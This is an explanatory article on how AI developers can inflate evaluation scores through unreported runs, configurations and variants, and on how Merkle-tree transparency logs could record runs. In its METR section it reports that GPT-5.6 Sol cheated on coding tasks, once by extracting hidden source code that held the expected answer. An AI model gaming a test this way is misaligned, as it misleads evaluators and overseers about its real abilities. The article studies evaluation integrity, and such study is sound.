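# Transparency logs and unreported AI evaluation runs

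## What can a single published evaluation leave out?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, under conditions the tester sets. In most evaluations of language models, the tester gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores its answers by a set rule. A set of tasks that many testers share is called a benchmark. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, customers use them to compare products, and regulators have begun to rely on evaluations too. Carro, Burnell and colleagues note in *PREP-Eval*, a proposed protocol for running evaluations, that the European Union's AI Act builds evaluations into several key provisions.

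The company that publishes a score has often run the test itself. It can repeat the test as many times as it can afford to, publish the result it likes and not report the others. A transparency log, a public record that people can add to but cannot alter without detection, seems like a natural remedy because a developer could enter every result in it. Whether that would help depends on what a published score leaves out.

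### What goes into a score

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects. A model reads the description of a problem and edits the code, and automated tests check whether the repair works. The score is the percentage of problems the model solves. A run is one execution of such an evaluation on one model, from the first prompt to the final score.

Every run has a configuration, meaning everything the tester fixes for it: the exact version of the model, the prompts, the tools the model may use, the sampling settings that govern how much chance enters its choice of words, the seed (a number that starts off the random choices) and the scoring rule. Much of this sits in the harness, the program around the model that controls what it sees and which tools it can call. The harness can greatly affect the score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores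 on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running its model GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. With the benchmark's official harness, which dropped the oldest parts of long histories, the model scored 13.3% on the public games. It scored 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised long histories instead.

Two runs rarely match, even with the same configuration. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and normally picks each at random, weighted by probabilities it has calculated. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero switches this randomness off, after which the model should in theory write the same text every time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs each of a dozen set-ups on SWE-bench Verified, half of them at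 temperature zero. One of the zero-temperature set-ups scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% across its ten runs. The paper lists rounding in the arithmetic, the way servers batch requests together and differences in hardware as causes. Small differences grow because the model reads its own earlier output as it works, so runs that diverge in the first few percent of the text can end in quite different solutions. Results can also vary when testers reach a model over the internet, because the host can change what runs under the model's name at any time, as *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) observes.

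An overall score can stay nearly the same across runs while results on individual tests change. In *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, five runs of one configuration gave overall scores with a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100, yet 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. On *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on one attempt at a task and 0.10 on another attempt at the same task.

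### Authentic, planned, and the only one

A reader who relies on a published result without having watched the run may want to check three claims about it. The first is that the result is authentic, meaning that the named model gave these answers in the stated configuration and the scoring rule produces this score. The second is that the tester planned it, settling the test and the scoring rule before seeing any results. The third is that it is the only result, meaning that the publisher has no unreported runs.

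A cryptographic hash helps with authenticity and planning, and takes little computing. It is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same one. People can therefore publish a document's hash to bind themselves to the document before they show it to anyone, and a hash published for this purpose is called a commitment. Suppose a developer finishes an evaluation plan on 1 March and publishes only its hash. The plan stays secret because nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text. On 1 April the developer publishes the plan itself. Anyone can now calculate its hash, and if the two match, the plan existed on 1 March exactly as it reads today. If the document is very short, such as a single score between 0 and 100, an outsider could hash every possible score until one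 matches, so the author first adds a long string of random characters. Scientists who preregister their studies get a similar effect without cryptography. Carro and colleagues describe how these scientists upload a plan to a repository that stamps it with the date and can keep it hidden until they choose to release it.

Suppose the developer's plan names the model version, 100 questions, the prompts, the settings and the scoring rule, and promises a single run, but does not name a seed. The developer runs the test and gets 78, then reruns it with other seeds and gets 81, 76, 87 and 80. It publishes the 87, together with the plan and every answer the model gave in that run. A sceptical reader hashes the plan and finds that it matches the commitment. She marks the answers herself and gets 87. Suppose she even has technical proof that the model wrote them. The result is authentic and the developer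 planned it, but the developer broke its promise of a single run, and its five scores average 80.4. The reader cannot discover this, because every document she can check concerns the run that scored 87.

Selective reporting is publishing some runs or analyses and withholding others because of how they came out. The selective-reporting gap is the difference between showing that a published result is authentic and showing that it is the only one.

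### What a developer can keep back

Repeat runs with other seeds are the simplest thing to leave out. Developers and researchers usually present results as a table with one score per system, a format that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says "suppresses the execution history behind each cell". Bjarnason and colleagues likewise complain that researchers too rarely report how many runs a score is based on.

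A developer can also try other configurations, such as a reworded prompt, a longer time limit or a different harness, and publish only the best result. Sometimes the developer discloses this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's flagship model, includes the line "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort" below its results. Effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. Readers can tell from this line that each score is the best of several, but not how much lower the others were.

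A single published evaluation can also leave out other checkpoints, the versions of a model saved at different points in training. A company can publish the score of a checkpoint that it never sells. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that in 2025 Meta denied inflating the scores of its Llama 4 model with results from an internal version, and that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later conceded that the company had "fudged" them.

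A published evaluation can also leave out whole benchmarks. Developers release most large models with a system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks. Carro and colleagues found that recent cards from some of the largest developers contained very little information on why the company had reported those particular benchmarks or whether it had tried others.

Finally, a developer can score the same answers in several ways and publish the score it prefers. This is easy to overlook because it doesn't require running the model again, and even a complete list of runs would not reveal it.

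### When leaving runs out misleads

Most unreported runs are innocent. Engineers run evaluations to find bugs in the harness, to check whether training is going well, or to pilot a test before paying for the full version, and publishing thousands of these runs would be of little use to readers. Carro and colleagues suggest that evaluators say in advance which tests will track progress during development and which will measure the finished model. A developer that keeps to this division can leave its development runs unpublished without misleading anyone.

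Withholding runs is misleading when the tester chooses which ones to publish by their results, because readers may then take the published score as typical. Dropping every run in which a server crashed is fine, but dropping only the crashed runs that scored badly is selective reporting. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka handled a similar problem well. They had AI agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the rules on which data the agents could use. Before excluding those ten, they traced every delivered program for the same violations. The exclusion lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695, and they published their verdict on each suspicious case with the reason for it.

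To outsiders, honestly correcting a result can look the same as picking the better number. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement over the following day. Astra's rate of hallucination, or confident falsehood, was listed as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points depending on "the exact checkpoint, scaffold, and evaluation run", and that the company had made fixes to give its best estimate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, raised the possibility that OpenAI had re-run tests under different conditions until the numbers improved. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes, because checkpoints, harnesses and graders often keep changing until the last days before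 a launch. Some of the edits favoured OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which is weak evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI was picking better numbers. Forlini's evidence does not settle which explanation is right, and she had it only because an internet archive happened to save the page several times that afternoon.

An evaluation can follow current disclosure advice and still leave out how many runs were made. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal department for innovation and industry (ISED), asks evaluators to state the model version, settings, prompts, scoring method, uncertainty and any conflict of interest, but not the number of runs. It asks for a confidence interval, and gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. That interval accounts for luck in which questions the test contained, but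 not for a developer running the test five times and reporting 83 because it was the highest score.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Testers occasionally publish scores that would normally go unreported. The ARC Prize Foundation maintains ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of puzzle games on which OpenAI had tripled its earlier model's score. The foundation tested Astra in time for the launch, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives twelve scores on the semi-private set of games, one for each of two harnesses at six levels of effort. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

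| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI put the 99.9% in the opening paragraph of its announcement and described the harness in a footnote. Someone who saw only the 99.9% could reasonably suppose that Astra had mastered the games under any conditions, while someone who saw only the 62.7% would underrate what customers can get from the model with features that OpenAI documents and sells. ARC Prize regards the two harnesses as measuring different things, how models compare on equal terms and how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it. It has promised to publish both results from now on, clearly labeled.

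Publishing both results did not prevent confusion. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison without mentioning the different harnesses.

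The full table also shows things that neither headline figure does. On the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Forlini also reports that the draft announcement OpenAI gave journalists before the launch listed Astra at 98.6%, the adapter's score at max effort, while the published 99.9% is the adapter's score at high effort. It looks as though OpenAI replaced one score from the table with a higher one. OpenAI said at the time that adjustments between draft and final version are normal.

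### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Astra's configuration changed from one number to the next. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests advanced models, published three very different figures from a single set of attempts.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave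 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because discarding those attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

The 11.3-hour figure, published alone, would have put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer notes. The 270-hour figure alone would have suggested that the model could do nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. Each figure is calculated correctly from the same records, but METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, in judging that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

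METR was also unusually open about another way results can go unreported. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. METR says it understood the review to cover only confidential information, and that it changed none of its conclusions because of it. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

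## How much can choosing among hidden runs change the result?

METR published all three of its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers could see how much they differed. A reader who gets only one figure can still estimate how much choosing among runs might have inflated it, but needs to know how much scores vary from run to run and how many runs the developer had to choose from.

### The best of N runs

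In the simplest case, a developer runs the same test N times, changing only the seed, and publishes the highest score. Let F(x) be the chance that a single run scores x or lower. The best of N independent runs scores x or lower only if all of them do, which has probability F(x)^N. If a single run has an even chance of scoring 80 or lower, the best of five has a 1 in 32 chance of doing so.

If a single run has probability F(x) of scoring x or less, the best of N independent runs has probability F(x)^N of doing so. With two or more runs, F(x)^N is smaller than F(x) unless F(x) is 0 or 1. The area between the two curves is the average gain from publishing the best run instead of one chosen at random. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to prove that the gain is positive whenever there are at least two runs and the scores vary.

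The gain depends on how the scores vary. If they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the gain equals the standard deviation multiplied by a number that depends only on N.

| Runs to choose from | Expected gain, in standard deviations | Expected gain if the standard deviation is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 |

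A standard deviation of two points is realistic for a coding benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues ran one set-up ten times and saw a 5.4-point spread, which is typical of a standard deviation of about 1.8 points.

The gain grows slowly with the number of runs. A developer needs twenty times as many runs to raise it from 2.3 points to 5.0, and the gain from a thousand runs would be only 6.5. Luck with seeds therefore can't make a weak model look like a strong one, but it can easily reverse the order of two models two or three points apart.

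### Repeats on the same questions

The margins of error that some developers publish with their scores usually overstate how much repeated runs would vary.

The usual formula for the standard deviation of a score assumes the model has the same independent chance of getting each question right. For a score of 80 on 100 questions, it gives 4 points, which is a good guide to how much the score would change if the tester wrote 100 new questions of the same kind. But a developer who repeats a run uses the same questions, and the model gets many of them right every time or wrong every time. Suppose it always gets 72 right, always gets 12 wrong and has an even chance on each of the other 16. Its average score is still 80, but only its results on those 16 questions vary between runs, so the standard deviation is 2 points.

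If the model gets question i right with probability p_i, independently of the other questions, the variance of the number of correct answers across repeats is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i). This is smaller than the variance the usual formula gives, by the number of questions times the variance of the p_i. The two are equal only if every question is equally hard for the model.

Selection is therefore difficult to spot. In the example, the best of 20 repeats would score 83.7 on average, and the usual 95% interval around that score runs from about 76.5 to 91. The true average of 80 is well inside the interval, so the published score looks ordinary. A gain of 3.7 points still matters when readers compare models. If two developers use the same 100 questions, an unusually easy set helps both, so much of the margin of error cancels out when their scores are compared, and lucky seeds may decide which model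 comes first.

### When the flattering result is a failure

Developers have a reason to want low scores on some safety tests, for instance when they hope to show that a model can't break into a computer network. The formula also works in reverse, so under the assumptions above, the lowest of 20 runs is 3.7 points below the average.

Choosing among hidden runs matters most when a model's average score is near a threshold. Suppose a company has promised to hold back any model that complies with more than 20% of harmful requests, and its model complies with 22% on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. A single run has a 16% chance of falling under the limit. The chance that at least one run falls under it is 58% with five runs and 97% with twenty.

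Many tests of dangerous abilities record only whether the model completes the task. If a model completes a hacking task 30% of the time, the chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. A developer that made five tries could publish one real failure almost every time, since the model would pass all five in only about one case in 400. But an attacker who can keep trying cares about the 83%. Publishing the best of several runs can therefore be more honest for a dangerous ability, although it makes the model look better than it is on a benchmark that customers use to compare products.

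### Correcting for the number of runs

A reader who knew N could undo much of the distortion. The invented developer that scored 78, 81, 76, 87 and 80 published the 87. Those scores have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. A reader who knew that, and knew that 87 was the best of five, would subtract 4.8 points and estimate the average at 82.2. This estimate is still above the real average of 80.4, because 87 was lucky even for a best of five, but it is far closer than 87. If the developer had published all five scores, the reader could have averaged them.

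The correction is impossible without N, the number of runs. For the same score of 87, the estimated average would be 87 if the score came from a single run, 79.2 if it was the best of 20 and 76.6 if it was the best of 100. Readers cannot tell N from the published run. Outsiders with access to the model can measure the standard deviation by running the test several times, but only the developer, or someone who was watching, knows how many runs the developer did.

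With a pass-or-fail test, correcting for hidden runs may leave the reader with almost no evidence. One failure in a single attempt is decent evidence that a model is unreliable at a task, since a model that succeeds 90% of the time would fail only one time in ten. But if the developer made 20 attempts and picked a failure to publish, a model that reliable would have had an 88% chance of failing at least once.

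All of this assumes that the hidden runs differ only by chance. When a developer chooses among different versions of a model or different prompts, some of the differences are real, and the "correct" score is much harder to determine. The people who run the best-known AI leaderboard have argued with their critics about this.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operators, now called Arena, turn these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of rating competitors from pairwise contests. Each AI model has a strength β, and the chance that model i beats model j is 1/(1 + e^(β_j − β_i)). The operators then convert the strengths to a chess-style rating scale, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of contests and an 11-point lead about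 52%.

Singh and colleagues combined several sources of data on the site, covering two million contests, 243 models and 42 providers. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They say they began the study after noticing that the site was showing one of their models to visitors less often than its rivals. In discussions with the operators, they learned that some providers were privately testing several unreleased variants of a model.

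The site's public data leave out private tests, so the researchers used a script to find them. From January to March 2025, it ran about 150 contests a day and asked each model who it was and who had trained it. This did little harm to the rankings, because the site discards votes on contests in which a model reveals its identity. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta just before it released Llama 4, as well as ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Some of the operators' own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, but a few wrong attributions would hardly change the overall finding. LMArena's own *Celebrating Community Impact* gave a higher total of more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside about 400 public models.

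Singh and colleagues never saw the private variants' scores, so they could not measure what Meta gained by having 27 to choose from. They estimated the possible gain by simulation, but their paper reports two different results. The summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, while the main text, using simulated votes, gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants. It looks as though they revised the simulation after the operators objected and left the old number in the summary.

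The operators objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the first simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that this width determined the answer. They have a point. By the multipliers for the best of N, a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 points from twenty requires about 27. The operators simulated identical models using real votes from the site and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5. A rough calculation supports them, since the sampling error on 3,000 evenly split votes is about 6 points. To gain 50 points, a provider would need variants that really differ in strength.

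The researchers also tried it on the live site. In March 2025 they entered the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names without telling the operators they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. They then entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each of which had done slightly better on different benchmarks. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

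The operators replied that the difference between the two identical entries was ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlapped. This is true, but it doesn't refute the researchers' claim that a provider can benefit from noise by keeping the better entry. The intervals extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11, and two identical entries with that much noise differ by 12 points on average. The 38-point gap between the larger models is a little more than two standard errors, so one of them was probably better on this test, though two entries are too few to be sure.

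### Lucky scores and better variants

The operators have two further defences. One is that the site keeps collecting votes on a model after its release, and new votes don't tend to favour the variant that did well in private by chance. If the old votes stay in the calculation, a lucky 11-point lead after 3,000 votes would shrink to about 6.6 points after another 2,000. This is an advantage over a fixed benchmark, where a published score keeps any gain from luck. The effect is weakest at launch, though, when news coverage of a new model is usually heaviest.

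They also argue that benchmarks are meant for choosing variants that are really better. In a statement reported by The Decoder, they called it a positive thing if private testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. This argument would be strong if the best variant on the leaderboard were also the best for customers, and if customers received it.

The model on a leaderboard may not be the one released to the public, and a higher score may not mean that a model is better in general. In April 2025 the leaderboard's operators complained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model they had listed was customised for human preference. They promised to add the public version. Singh and colleagues also found signs that a model can get better at the leaderboard without getting better in general. They trained three copies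 of a small model with different amounts of data from the site. On a test built from the site's prompts, the copy with no such data beat a rival model 23.5% of the time, and the copy with 70% such data beat it 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, the copy with 70% scored slightly lower than the copy with none, at 65.9% against 66.5%. The operators objected that an AI judge had marked the first test, so it couldn't show what would happen with human voters, which is a fair limit on what the test shows about the size of the effect. Private testing also supplies some of this data, because a provider can collect the prompts that visitors send to its variants. Cohere's share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

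Singh and colleagues proposed that the site ban providers from retracting scores, permanently publish the results of all variants, including private ones, and limit each provider to a stated number of variants, perhaps three at a time. They also asked providers to disclose how many variants they had tested. That count alone would help a good deal, because a reader who knew that a model was the best of 27 equally good variants, with 3,000 votes each, could work out that luck had added about 10 points to its score.

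The operators did not adopt the ban. They replied that they had published their rules on testing unreleased models in March 2024, that the rules let any provider test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that they had always published results only for models the public can use. The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows several private variants. A provider can withdraw one before the test is finished, and the operators share the results with the provider privately. If the provider releases a model tested this way, the operators mark its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. A more recent version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. For models that are already public, nobody can stop a test once it has begun, and the operators will release the score. Neither version requires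 anyone to publish the number of private variants behind a score, so readers still can't make the correction.

### 2,430 versions of one experiment

Providers on Chatbot Arena choose among variants of a model. Researchers who study how models behave can also choose among variants of the test, which can produce a much wider range of results. Vaccaro (2026) demonstrated this in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* with anchoring, people's tendency to shift an estimate towards a number they have just seen. Psychologists have replicated the effect many times in humans.

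Vaccaro tested whether language models do the same. She used nine models from three families, three system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a question), three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of including the anchor in the text, and five questions, and she analyzed the results both with and without outliers. These choices combine into 2,430 versions of the experiment. For each version she calculated an index that is zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when it pulls the estimate towards itself. Humans typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' results ranged from below zero, where the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1.0.

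A researcher could therefore report that language models show human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, and could defend any of these results. Vaccaro points out that even a check for robustness can be selective. A report that the effect appears "across three models from different families" sounds thorough, but there are 84 ways to choose three models out of nine. Changing the last of her choices, the rule for outliers, doesn't require a new run.

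Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative and does not claim to settle whether models have this bias. The spread is not all noise, since one model may be easier to anchor than another. These real differences make selection harder to correct for. Repeated runs have one true average, and N is enough to estimate it, but there may be no single true answer across 2,430 versions, so a reader would need to know which versions the researcher tried and what happened in each. Vaccaro wants researchers to commit in advance to the whole set they will try and then report all of it.

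### What a re-run can catch

Whether a re-run exposes this selection depends on what the developer chose. If it picked a lucky seed, a re-run with a fresh seed will tend to bring the score back down. A re-run with the developer's own seed will give the same lucky score if the software reproduces its results exactly. If the developer picked the best of 20 prompts because that prompt suits the model, a re-run with the same prompt will confirm the score without revealing the other 19. Vaccaro makes the same point about published code, which lets anyone reproduce the approach researchers took but not the ones they tried and abandoned.

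Even picking a lucky seed is hard to prove from one score. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points and a developer reports the best of five, a fresh run will score 2.3 points lower on average. But when a developer honestly reports a single run, a second run will also score at least that much lower about one time in five. Repeating the test many times would establish the true average, but the developer could still have run it once and been lucky. The pattern becomes clear only over many scores. If a developer published 25 results, each the best of five, they would exceed the true averages by a mean of 2.3 points, while for 25 honest single runs the mean difference would be zero, give or take 0.4.

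Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the GPQA Diamond score reported at release with the score Epoch AI measured itself. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
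| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. It looked in particular for developers that ask a model each question several times and score the most common answer, and found no sign of this.

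The comparison is good evidence against large inflation on this benchmark, but weaker evidence against small inflation. Leaving out Mistral, whose figure came from a third party that the company endorsed, six of the seven models have a higher reported score than Epoch found, and the average excess is 1.1 points. That is about half of what the best of five runs would add if the standard deviation were 2 points, but it is also about what chance could produce with so few models. Epoch's significance test probably understates the evidence of a difference. Its standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points are about the size that luck in the choice of 198 questions would produce, but Epoch and the developers used the same questions, so most of that luck cancels out and a smaller difference would be meaningful.

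GPQA also gives developers relatively few choices. Each question has a short answer and needs no elaborate harness, unlike the puzzle games on which OpenAI tripled its score by changing two settings. How well a model's score holds up can depend on the benchmark. Llama 4 Maverick's GPQA score held up to within 2.8 points, but the version on Chatbot Arena was a specially customised model. Epoch warns that its results may not hold for other benchmarks, or for other models from the same developers.

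*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Selective reporting may explain some of that disagreement, but different prompts, settings and model versions would also produce it.

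Usually nobody can tell which, because the details needed for a proper re-run are missing. Reuel and colleagues looked for basic settings such as the temperature and the prompt template, and 96.5% of the results lacked at least one. When developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

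## How does a transparency log work, and what does it prove?

The settings that Reuel and colleagues found missing from most published results would fit in a record of a few hundred bytes. A developer who entered that record in a transparency log right after the run could not change it later without being detected. Transparency logs come from web security, where engineers built them to expose forged certificates.

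### Forged certificates

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it must check that the encryption key it receives belongs to the bank and not to someone intercepting the connection. The website sends a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular key belongs to a particular domain name. Companies called certificate authorities sign certificates, and a browser accepts a certificate for any site from any authority on its list, so one compromised authority can endanger any site. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued certificates for domains they did not own, including Google's. Browsers accepted the certificates because the signatures were genuine, and Google had no public list where it could have spotted a certificate it had never requested.

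Engineers at Google responded by designing Certificate Transparency, in which authorities put the certificates they issue into public logs. The owner of a domain can search the logs for certificates it did not ask for, and browsers can refuse any certificate that comes without evidence of logging. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued the first version as RFC 6962 in 2013 and the second, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, as RFC 9162 in 2021. The companies that run web logs have not adopted the second version, but it uses the same tree and proofs as the first and explains in more detail how to check them.

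An authority can still issue a bad certificate under this system, but the domain's owner has a good chance of noticing. Laurie and colleagues point out that the method would work for any kind of data, provided the log has some rule about what it accepts. Certificate logs accept only certificates that lead back to an approved authority, because otherwise anyone could fill them with junk. A log for evaluations could similarly accept only entries signed by developers and testers who had registered with it.

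### Eight evaluations in a tree

An entry in such a log would describe one run. It could hold:

- a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced
- a hash of the test set
- a hash of the rest of the configuration, from the prompts to the scoring rule
- the score
- the developer's digital signature on all of this, which only the holder of a secret key can make and anyone can check with the matching public key

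The hashes keep the entry short and let the developer keep the weights and questions secret. An auditor who gets the files later can check them against the hashes. A careful developer would also include a hash of the model's answers, so that someone could regrade them.

Suppose a log has eight entries from several companies. The third comes from the invented developer that ran its test five times and published only the best score, 87. The log's operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that Ralph Merkle devised in 1979. The operator first hashes each entry, giving h1 to h8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so that h1 and h2 give h12, h3 and h4 give h34, and so on. Two more rounds leave a single hash, the root.

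```
                      root
                /              \
          h1234                  h5678
         /     \                /     \
      h12       h34          h56       h78
     /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

If H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end, the hash of an entry is H(0 ‖ entry), and every hash higher up is H(1 ‖ left ‖ right). Without the 0 and the 1, someone could join h1 and h2 into one string and claim that the string was itself an entry. Its hash would be h12, which is in the tree, so the log would appear to contain an entry that nobody had submitted.

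The root depends on every entry and on their order. If the operator changed the third entry's score from 87 to 89, then h3, h34, h1234 and the root would change, and the other eleven hashes would stay the same.

The number of entries is usually not a power of two. In that case, the log splits the list at the largest power of two below its length, so the left side is always a full tree. With six entries, the left side is h1234, the right side is h56, and the root is the hash of those two.

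### Proving that an entry is in the log

A reader who has the root and a copy of the third entry can check that the entry is in the log without downloading the other seven. The operator sends her an inclusion proof, which in this case has three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. She then does the following:

1. She hashes the entry itself and gets h3.
2. She hashes h3 together with h4 and gets h34.
3. She hashes h12 together with h34 and gets h1234.
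4. She hashes h1234 together with h5678 and compares the result with the root.

If the result matches, the entry is in the tree. The operator can't forge a proof for a missing entry, because that would require finding two different inputs with the same hash.

The proof stays short even when the log is very long, because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256, a common hash function with a 32-byte output. For a billion entries, it would need 30 hashes.

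### Proving that the log only grew

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in one version of the log. The operator supplies a consistency proof to show that a newer version still contains everything in an older one.

Suppose the reader saved the root, h1234, when the log had four entries. The log now has eight entries, and she has the new root too. The operator sends her one hash, h5678. If hashing h1234 together with h5678 gives her the new root, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

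The proof from six entries to eight is longer because the old root, the hash of h1234 and h56, does not appear in the tree of eight. The operator has to send h1234, h56 and h78 so that she can rebuild both roots. She hashes h1234 with h56 and checks that she gets the old root. She then hashes h56 with h78 to get h5678, hashes h1234 with that, and checks that she gets the new root.

Suppose the operator replaced the third entry with a better-scoring one after the sixth entry arrived. The left half of the new tree would then have a different hash, x. To pass her checks, the operator would need a single value that gives the old root when hashed with h56 and the new root when hashed with h5678. Only h1234 gives the old root and only x gives the new one, so the operator has no valid proof to send. Laurie and colleagues show that a consistency proof needs at most one more hash than the tree's height,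 which is at most 21 hashes for a million entries.

### Tree heads and monitors

All of these checks start from a root, and the reader needs to know that the root came from the log. The operator therefore regularly signs a short statement of the number of entries, the root and the time, called a signed tree head or, in newer logs, a checkpoint. Because of the signature, the operator can't disown a root later. If the operator ever signs two tree heads that no consistency proof can connect, anyone who has both can prove that it cheated.

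Web certificate logs don't add certificates immediately. They return a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, commonly 24 hours, and if the certificate never appears, the promise is evidence against the operator. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a bad certificate could be in use for up to twice that period before anyone could find it in the log, because the operator may also hand out a tree head that is one full period old. Evaluation results are rarely so urgent, so a log for them could make the developer wait until the entry was in the tree.

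The time in a tree head comes from the operator's own clock, so a dishonest operator could sign a false time. A reader who saved the tree head on 1 March doesn't depend on that clock, because everything the head covers must have existed by then. In either case, the date is only the latest date the entry could have been created, so an entry that reached the log on 1 March could describe a run from January or earlier.

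Monitors read the log's entries. They download every new entry, rebuild the root from what they have downloaded, and compare it with the signed one. On the web, most monitors look for certificates issued for particular domains. A developer could watch an evaluation log for results that someone had signed with a stolen copy of its key, and an outsider could look for two entries with the same model and test set but different scores. The log doesn't detect bad entries itself, so if nobody looks, one can stay there indefinitely with valid proofs.

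### Two versions of the same log

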